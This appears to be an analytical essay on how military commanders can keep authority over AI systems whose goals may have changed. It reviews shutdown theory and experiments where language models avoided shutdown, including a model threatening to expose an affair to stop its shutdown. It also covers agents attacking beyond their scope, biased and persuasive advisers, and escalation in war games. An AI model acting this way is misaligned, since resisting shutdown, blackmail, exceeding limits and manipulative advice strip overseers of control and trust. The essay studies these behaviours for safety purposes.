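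Now suppose the agent's goal has changed, and it gives firing a value of 10 whatever the captain wants. It still expects her to refuse 40% of the time.

| | Serves the captain, but is unsure what she wants | Has a changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | −2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 6 | 6 |

Waiting is worth the same to both agents, but the second agent can get 10 by not waiting. It learns nothing about its own goal from the captain's refusal, so to this agent she is only a possible obstacle.

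These sums include no loss from resisting the captain. If resisting reduced the value of the outcome by more than 4, the agent with the changed goal would wait. The attempt might also fail. If the agent is then switched off, with a value of 0, resisting is better than waiting only when it has more than a 60% chance of success. Monitoring therefore matters for much the same reason as in Feaver's account.

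The calculation also depends on whether the captain suspects anything. If she trusts the agent and refuses only 2% of its proposals, waiting is worth 9.8, and resisting is better only if it would succeed more than 98% of the time. An agent whose goal had changed might therefore obey for years, because obeying would barely interfere with that goal, and begin to resist when the captain grew suspicious. A long record of obedience would be weak evidence that the agent still had the right goal.

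### When the commander can be wrong

The game also assumes that the captain judges correctly. Suppose instead that she is right with probability *q*, whether firing would be good or bad. For the agent that is unsure what she wants, waiting is then worth

0.6 × q × 10 + 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−20) = 14q − 8

This is positive as long as she is right more than about 57% of the time. Below that rate, the agent does best to switch itself off.

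A more confident agent is harder to overrule. If it calculates a 95% chance that firing is good for the captain, firing at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is better only if she is right more than about 90% of the time. A completely certain agent will wait only for a person who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes behave this way. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

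Even competent people make mistakes in battle. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, and a system with exactly the right goal might have had good reason to ignore them. So disobedience doesn't prove that a system's goal has changed, and a system that always obeyed would also obey mistaken orders.

Later work makes the result look more fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers people and machines that know different things. In this version, a machine can have reason to avoid shutdown even by a perfectly rational person, because she may lack a fact that it has. Sharing more information can make the machine defer either more or less.

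Uncertainty also helps only if the machine is uncertain about the goal itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine a system that programmers tell to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximise satisfaction.

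A more basic difficulty for a military commander is that the agent in the first column of the table defers because its goal is to serve the captain. If retraining or tampering changes that goal, the agent loses its reason to defer. Designers who want it to obey even then need to make its obedience depend on something else.

### Making a machine willing to stop

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

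Penalizing the system for each kind of resistance would not remove its reason to resist. Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The system would look for methods that the penalties don't cover, as the imaginary drone did when it lost points for killing its operator and attacked the communication tower instead.

Researchers have considered a system that gains nothing from resisting shutdown. Suppose a planning agent expects 100 points from completing its mission, and its designers also award points for shutting down when a captain presses a button. If they award 50, the agent gains by preventing her from pressing it. If they award 150, the agent gains by provoking her to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Only 100 would leave the agent indifferent, and the right award changes whenever the mission goes better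 or worse than expected.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, proposed a correction that keeps the two sides equal. In the simplest version, the agent's score is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f if somebody does

where *U_N* scores the mission, *U_S* scores shutting down properly, and *f* is an adjustment. For each action the agent might take, *f* is the mission score it would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown score it would expect if somebody did. It therefore expects the same total either way. It will shut down when the captain presses the button, and it won't accept even a tiny loss to its mission just to make her more or less likely to press it.

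But an indifferent agent also won't accept even a tiny loss to make sure that the machines it builds or launches can be stopped. If fitting twenty drones with a receiver for stop orders would delay the mission by a minute, it leaves the receivers out. If the captain then switched off the agent, the drones would carry on. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this by distinguishing a system's decision to obey a shutdown order from whether the system and all its subordinate machines have actually shut down.

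The other problem is that the agent may arrange to be shut down when it gets bad news. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to score 5. But it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. The adjustment gives it the same 10 if the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. On the patrol ship, a planning agent of this kind might arrange for someone to switch it off whenever its convoy came under heavy attack, which is when the captain would most need a plan.

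Even "shut down" is hard to define. If an interceptor is in the air when the captain gives the order, should the combat system stop guiding it at once, or steer it somewhere safe first? Soares and colleagues raise the same question about a system running heavy machinery on a building site. An instruction to finish safely before stopping would let the system keep working for a while, and a system whose goal had changed might misuse that time.

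### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. He describes the agent as having preferences, but says that readers who object can imagine an agent that merely acts as if it had them.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it has no aversion to tampering with the button as such.

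The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and in either it can discover between zero and five facts. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short-life outcome with a long-life one. Thornley shows that, if the agent's preferences are also complete, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

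The third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. In some cases, a patient agent will also give up something now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is a problem for armed forces because a planning agent needs patience to be of any use in a campaign that lasts weeks, but patience also gives it more reason to prepare against attempts to stop it.

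An agent that leaves the button alone must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so each condition is a place to look for a solution. Thornley explores giving up completeness, the condition that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Under his proposal, called POST, an agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers five facts to four whether both lives are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short life and any long one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer life.

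In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. The training reduced the reward for lengths an agent kept choosing, so the agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this safety greatly reduces what an agent achieves. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets 100 coins, while an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. This shortfall grows with the number of coins on offer. Yet the second agent gets a perfect score on the usefulness measure that Cullen and colleagues report, because that measure compares it only with what was possible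 in a game of the same length.

The consequences could be severe on a warship. A navy wants the ship's systems to accept shutdown by the captain but resist it by enemy missiles. A system that is indifferent to how long it runs might accept both, unless its designers could limit the indifference to lawful orders. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. Among other things, it proposes that a system's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

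### Are real systems like this?

All of these models describe agents that consistently choose whatever best serves their preferences. Thorstad doubts that the models show much about real AI systems. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but a system may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. The order changes what the dog prefers to do, so a theorem about an agent's preferences before it receives an order doesn't establish what the agent will do when told to stop.

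Thorstad also criticises a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of values that performs perfectly in training. For each set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can make another that avoids it by swapping the values of shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to. With several such states, the sets that favour shutdown are a small minority. Thorstad replies that what a system learns in training carries over to new situations, just as a person who has learned not to steal doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal an unattended albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier theorems, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is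 weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

This is a good reply to the claim that all fitting values are equally likely. But the game-playing agent that ran past its coin shows that a system can wrongly apply what it learned. Thorstad is also arguing against the view that AI systems would resist shutdown while destroying humanity, which is a far more extreme failure than disobeying some orders. He says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but won't eat him. For a captain, even occasional disobedience is a problem, since a system that ignores one order in a hundred could shoot down an airliner. Thorstad's argument also relies on the system caring about what people want, which a change of goals could remove.

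### Do current models stop when told to?

Researchers have tested this on language models, almost always with office or programming tasks. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown and kept solving problems 88% to 95% of the time.

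In that version, the models were told to finish the task but had no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* studied the same set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, not to preserve itself. When the researchers stated clearly that accepting shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted. Thorstad adds that three leading models also no longer resisted when the researchers explained either how to shut down or why.

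So the experiment is poor evidence that these models value their own survival, but it is less reassuring about a system whose goal has changed. The models avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them from finishing a task, and a goal acquired in training could give a model the same reason. Clearer instructions might not help in that case, because an instruction to finish wouldn't have caused the resistance. Commanders also can't count on instructions being clear. An officer gave human Patriot crews an ambiguous order to bring their launchers to ready, and a pilot died.

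In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven recent models. They took records of AI agents partway through programming work, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what each model did next. The six versions of the order ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether an order came from its real operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of work.

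The researchers also ran a version with no signature to check, and another with false stop orders hidden in files the models were reading. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the order | Failed to stop when it couldn't | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
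| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last two columns matter to armed forces because an enemy will send false orders. Gemini nearly always obeyed its operator, but it also obeyed most of the impostors. Fable 5 ignored almost all of the impostors, but it also ignored its operator nearly a quarter of the time when it had no signature to check. When the models had no signature to check and failed to stop, 77% of the time they kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, which would be easy to miss.

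Some models checked the signature, learned that the order was genuine, and still didn't stop. In tests built from real programmers' sessions, this accounted for about 61% of the failures. The models' most common stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But nearly a fifth of the failures in these tests came from models that agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, so some of what the researchers counted as resistance looks more like choosing the wrong option by mistake.

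These results also bear on whether models pursue goals consistently. In the programmers' sessions, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain orders to stop, but the average across all six versions of the order was 6.1%. An agent calculating how best to finish its task would have no obvious reason to respond so differently to different wordings. This sensitivity to wording makes deliberate, sustained resistance less likely, but it also makes failures harder to predict.

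A model may behave better if it recognises a test. Other AI models rated the transcripts based on standard benchmarks as almost certainly tests, but rated those based on real sessions about as likely to be tests as transcripts of genuine use. The 1.4% failure rate in the transcripts based on real sessions is therefore probably the most informative of the averages.

Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given to the models in their instructions. A model with a misaligned goal from training might resist more. They also tested only what a model does after it receives the order, so a model that talked its operator out of giving the order would have scored perfectly.

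Thorstad describes a test by Anthropic that comes closer to that second danger. The researchers gave a Claude 4 model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke this kind of behaviour, so the test shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

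### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the test was scored.

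It is hard to say whether the agents' goals had changed. They may have been pursuing the task OpenAI gave them, to do well in a hacking test, far beyond its limits. Or OpenAI may have wanted them to solve the test's problems, but training had taught them to pursue the score instead, which would be a goal change. METR's finding about the scoring fits the second explanation slightly better. Neither explanation implies that the agents wanted freedom or survival, and METR's conclusion about their motive doesn't settle whether they would have stopped if someone had told them to.

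The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so these figures don't show what the public would see. Astra's task was to attack computer systems, so this looks more like taking an assigned task too far than pursuing a new goal.

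At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. The public reports don't show whether a different goal caused this, but the decision shows that a developer could detect the problem and hold the model back.

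Respecting limits and stopping on command seem to be separate abilities. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never ignored a genuine order to stop, yet it made unrequested attacks in about one in sixteen of the British simulations. A captain could probably stop such an agent once she knew what it was doing. But she might not notice until the damage was done, because an agent that exceeds its orders while pursuing her own mission may look as if it is doing its job well.

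## Is a commander safe if a system with changed goals can only advise?

Limiting a system to advice seems to remove most of the danger of disobedience. If the patrol ship's combat system can only advise, its interceptors can't hurt anyone unless a person agrees to fire. The captain doesn't need to know whether the system would accept an order to stop, because she can ignore its advice. A crude goal change would also be easy to spot. If the system now aims to destroy everything that flies towards the ship, it will recommend shooting down the scheduled morning flight, and somebody will question the recommendation.

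This is a good argument for keeping such a system away from the interceptors, but the system can also do harm that needs nobody's agreement. If its changed goals lead it to leave a missile off its list of threats, the missile can hit the ship without the captain approving anything. Where harm does depend on her agreement, the argument holds only if she can recognise bad advice, which is hard when the system has its facts right and each recommendation is only slightly wrong.

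### How much can she learn from a biased adviser?

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different outcome. Economists usually call this the Crawford–Sobel model.

In its simplest version, the combat system observes how dangerous a contact is, a number *ω* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It sends the captain a report, and she chooses a response *a* on the same scale. A response of 0 leaves the contact alone, and suppose that anything from 0.8 up means firing. Each side loses more the further the response is from its own ideal:

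captain's loss = (a − ω)²

system's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The captain wants a response that matches the danger, but the system's goal favours a response higher by *b*, the bias. If *b* is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, the goal favours a response of 0.6.

Suppose first that the captain knows *b*. If the system adds 0.1 to every report, she can subtract 0.1. But then the system would do better by adding 0.2, so she would have to subtract 0.2, and no exact figure would stay believable. Sobel and Crawford show that the adviser can credibly report only which of several ranges the danger falls in. The largest possible number of ranges is the largest *N* for which

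2N(N − 1)b < 1

When *b* is 0.1, the system reports dangers below 0.3 as "low" and the rest as "high". The captain responds to each report with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the response that best serves the system's goals is 0.4, which is equally far from both. Reporting "low" below that point and "high" above it serves those goals better than lying would. When *b* is 0.25 or more, reporting "high" for every contact serves them better, and the captain learns nothing from the reports.

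The captain's knowledge protects her from exaggeration, but it also means she gets much less information. With a *b* of 0.1, her response to a "high" report is 0.65, so she never fires on the system's advice alone, even when the contact is certainly a missile.

Now suppose the system's goal has changed without her knowledge. She believes *b* is zero and follows every report exactly. The system can then get the response it favours by reporting the truth plus *b*, except near the top of the scale, where it can't report more than 1. The table compares the two captains' average losses.

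| Bias *b* | Ranges the system can credibly report | Average loss if she knows *b* | Average loss if she trusts every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.052 |

Surprisingly, the deceived captain does better on average in all three rows than the captain who knows about the bias. The deceived captain's responses are slightly wrong in a consistent direction, while the other captain has to guess within wide ranges. Trusting the system is worse than ignoring it only when *b* is above about a third.

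This result depends on counting small errors as almost harmless, which is a poor assumption for a decision to fire. With a *b* of 0.1, the trusting captain fires at every contact whose danger is between 0.7 and 0.8, a tenth of all contacts, and she would have let them all go if she had known their true danger. She has also lost real authority, because nearly every response is the one that best serves the system's goal, even though she approved them all.

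### Real models exaggerate openly

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the adviser's position. Each model received a number, a bias *b* and the payoff rule, and wrote a message to a receiver. The theory predicts vague messages, but the models mostly stated the true number plus the bias. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to be honest, or to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

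The receiver could easily subtract exaggeration this regular because it was a program that had learned from earlier pairs of messages and true numbers. A captain with a good record of past reports could do the same, but one who believed each report as given would be wrong by the full amount of the exaggeration.

The models seem able to be more strategic than this. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. In every test the bias came from the instructions, so the results don't establish how a model would report if training had changed its goal.

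### Can an adviser talk people round?

The Crawford–Sobel captain judges each report coolly by what it is likely to mean. Real people also respond to how well an adviser argues.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

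The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved people 4.1 points more than they did.

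In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether listeners felt lied to.

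A command post differs from this setting. The volunteers were paid strangers with little at stake, and they talked for a median of 14 minutes. An officer knows that her adviser is a machine, has rules of engagement to follow, and may have only a minute. She also knows her subject, which may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points instead of 7.0 among volunteers who knew more about an issue.

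The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from about 13 points to about 2 when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned them again five to ten months later. But a strike can't be undone if an officer later changes her mind, so an adviser needs to persuade her only until she gives the order. She may also consult the same system every day, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

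These experiments make it unsafe to assume that a person will notice when a persuasive machine is misleading them. They don't show how often an officer would approve an attack she would otherwise have refused.

### Do AI advisers lean differently from officers?

A persuasive adviser is less worrying if it recommends what an experienced officer would have done anyway. Researchers have compared the two in war games, where players make decisions in an imaginary crisis.

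*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest comparison, because its players were advisers. In the game, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, recommended actions to an American president after Chinese militia boats gathered near an American aircraft carrier close to Taiwan. The teams first chose a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams recommended what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with each model writing a whole team's discussion.

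GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models' choices therefore differed from the experts' but were not more aggressive on every action.

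When the researchers added the president's orders to the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels more often. The orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 may have been putting the crews' lives first, as instructed, but an officer who had just told it to avoid escalation might not expect more recommendations to fire.

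All three models are old now. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It could choose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

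In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

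### What the nuclear games can't show

The models in Payne's games played leaders, not advisers. But Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that armed forces already use such models to support decisions and shape strategists' discussions, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles.

The games also had no human players, so they can't show that officers would have been more restrained. A model may have treated nuclear weapons as game pieces because it was playing a game. And the rules encouraged escalation, since every game produced a winner and some scenarios included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again.

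Another criticism concerns random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne included them in the models' totals. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The criticism is fair for the totals, although Payne does say that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. Accidents affected only about 7% of choices, so they can't explain why the models never conceded anything.

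A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. In a later article there, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. If the rules of the games cause it, a real adviser might not have the same tendency to escalate. But if the tendency comes from training, an adviser could bring it into a command post even if its goal did not change after training.

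### Rival advisers

A captain who distrusts one adviser could ask for a second opinion. Even simple advisers can help her if their biases point in opposite directions. Suppose one system adds 0.1 to every report and another subtracts 0.1. If the danger is 0.5, she receives reports of 0.6 and 0.4, and she can tell from the gap that at least one is wrong. More strategic systems might report 0.9 and 0.1. She would still know that at least one was wrong, but she would learn little about the danger.

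If both systems add 0.1, the commander receives 0.6 from each and has no warning that anything is wrong. This is likely if the two are copies of one model, because the same retraining or tampering would have changed both.

Shared data has a similar effect on ordinary mistakes. If each adviser wrongly calls a harmless contact hostile with probability *p*, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the chance that both are wrong about it is

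p² + r · p(1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 5%. Two independent advisers are both wrong about one harmless contact in 400. With a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong about one in 38. With a correlation of 1, they are both wrong about one in 20, so the second adviser adds nothing.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for military advisers, but the war games suggest it could be high. Lamparth and colleagues found that when a model simulated a team, the members rarely disagreed, even when told to. The researchers call this "farcical harmony" and expect more capable models to do better. One model wrote every part, so separate copies with different instructions might disagree more.

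Buying the second adviser from another company should help, but perhaps not enough. The three models in Payne's games came from competing companies and behaved very differently in other respects, but none made any concessions. A president who consulted all three about backing down might mistake their shared leaning for independent agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that even if both sides of a dispute have equally good AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions it will argue for.

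The second adviser could also be a human officer with her own sources of information. She would be less likely to share the machine's bias, but she might lose the argument. If the machine can make three points for each of hers, the captain has to judge the evidence by its quality rather than its quantity.

### Checking advice against what happened

A captain can discover a bias by comparing reports with the truth. After her crew board a suspicious boat, she knows whether the system was right about it. Suppose that individual reports typically miss by 0.2 in either direction. To tell a consistent bias from chance, she needs roughly

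(2 × 0.2 ÷ b)²

checked contacts. That is 16 for a bias of 0.1 and 64 for a bias of 0.05, which a busy patrol ship might manage in a few months. She would have to start again after any update that could have changed the bias.

Checking the system's advice against outcomes works much less well for the decisions that matter most. If a commander fires at a drone and it sinks, she may never learn whether it was hostile. Her records of which contacts were hostile will then cover mainly those she spared, and these may not reveal a bias that appears only when the system recommends firing.

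Serious crises are also too rare to provide a useful record, and nobody can collect outcomes from nuclear wars. An adviser that gives disastrous advice in one crisis out of four would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten crises without doing so, and few commanders will see ten.

Good behaviour in ordinary conditions may not carry over to a crisis. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out threats. On the 19th turn, just before time ran out, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

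Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the other differences between scenarios. Even so, a navy that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have learned little about how it would advise an admiral with an hour left before a deadline.

### Taking more time

The captain normally has time to think about advice. She can read a recommendation twice, phone someone or sleep on it, whereas with an interceptor she has only seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues found some experimental support for slowing an adviser down. When they limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the coached debaters' own, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. But it was still equally persuasive, so a slower adviser could still be very persuasive.

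A crisis removes much of this protection. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, cites the nuclear-policy researcher Tong Zhao's point that planners have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. The captain would then have more to read and less time to check it, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI is persuasive because it makes many claims.

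Having time to review advice doesn't help either if the commander sees no reason to use it. Suppose a planning agent whose goal now favours confrontation recommends moving a ship's patrol line one kilometre closer to a hostile coast each week. The captain has seven days to consider each move, and every new line looks much like the last. After six months she has approved every move, and the ship is 26 kilometres closer. She could have noticed the shift by comparing each new line with the admiral's original order instead of with the previous week's line.

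## Which arrangements keep authority when a system's goals cannot be trusted?

In the simplest approval arrangement, the patrol ship's combat system requests the captain's consent and its own software waits for her answer. If a goal change or an enemy stops the software from waiting, the system can fire without her consent. Engineers who work on nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft have faced a similar problem for decades. They can't be sure what a thief, an unconscious pilot or a complicated program will do, so they add simpler devices that restrict what any of them can do.

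### A lock the system cannot open

Around 1960, the United States had authority over the nuclear bombs aboard allied aircraft in Germany and Turkey but very little control over them. American inspectors found the bombs ready for use, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, American control consisted of an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without permission, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

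The permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming until somebody enters a code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists other measures with the same purpose. Sensors can detect tampering and disable the warhead, and crews can store a critical part elsewhere until an authorising message arrives. In later designs, an attempt to bypass the lock ruins the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

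The two-person rule protects the launch itself. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the order against a sealed code and turn two keys at once, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre must do the same.

None of this depends on the good intentions of whoever wants to fire, so the same approach should work against a machine. The navy could put a switch in the circuit between the patrol ship's combat system and its interceptors, and have it close only when the captain turns a key. The system could still track and aim, but no command it sent could close the switch. The switch would need to be off any network and have no software that an update could change. A password typed at the console would be a poor substitute because the combat system might read it.

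If the captain turns the key for every shot, the lock slows her response. A sea-skimming missile at 900 metres per second leaves a person about ten seconds to decide. If turning the key takes five of them, she has five left to decide, and the ship has no time for a second interceptor. She could instead unlock the launcher for two hours before entering the strait. This avoids the delay when a missile arrives, but the lock gives no protection during those two hours. American bombers on alert have used a compromise, in which crews unlock the warheads before take-off but a second coded switch prevents their release until an authorisation arrives.

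The lock also opens whether or not the captain has a good reason to turn the key. If the system persuades her that an airliner is a missile, she will unlock the launcher herself.

### Limits on area, time, targets and ammunition

A captain who has unlocked the launcher can still limit the damage. A satellite receiver separate from the combat system can break the firing circuit when the ship leaves a permitted area, and a clock can break it after two hours. The crew can connect four interceptors and leave the rest disconnected.

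Limits on time, interceptors and area work best together. A launcher that can fire every ten seconds could take 720 shots in a two-hour window, if the ship has that many interceptors. If only four are connected, the system can't fire more than four, whatever its goal. An area limit has to cover where the interceptors fly as well as where the ship is, since a ship inside its permitted area can fire at something far outside it.

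These limits cause no delay until the ship reaches one. If six missiles arrive and only four interceptors are connected, the crew may have less than 30 seconds to connect more.

Limits on target type are harder to enforce from outside the combat system, because a device that can recognise targets must do much of that system's job. A separate radar could enforce a cruder limit based on speed. Airliners cruise at roughly 250 metres per second, so a rule against firing at anything slower than 280 metres per second would protect most of them and still allow shots at the missiles in the earlier example. But it would leave the ship defenceless against slow drones, and a strong tailwind could push an airliner over the threshold.

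### A simple program that takes over

In run-time assurance, a simple program monitors a more complicated controller and intervenes when the controller is about to break a limit. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. It compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

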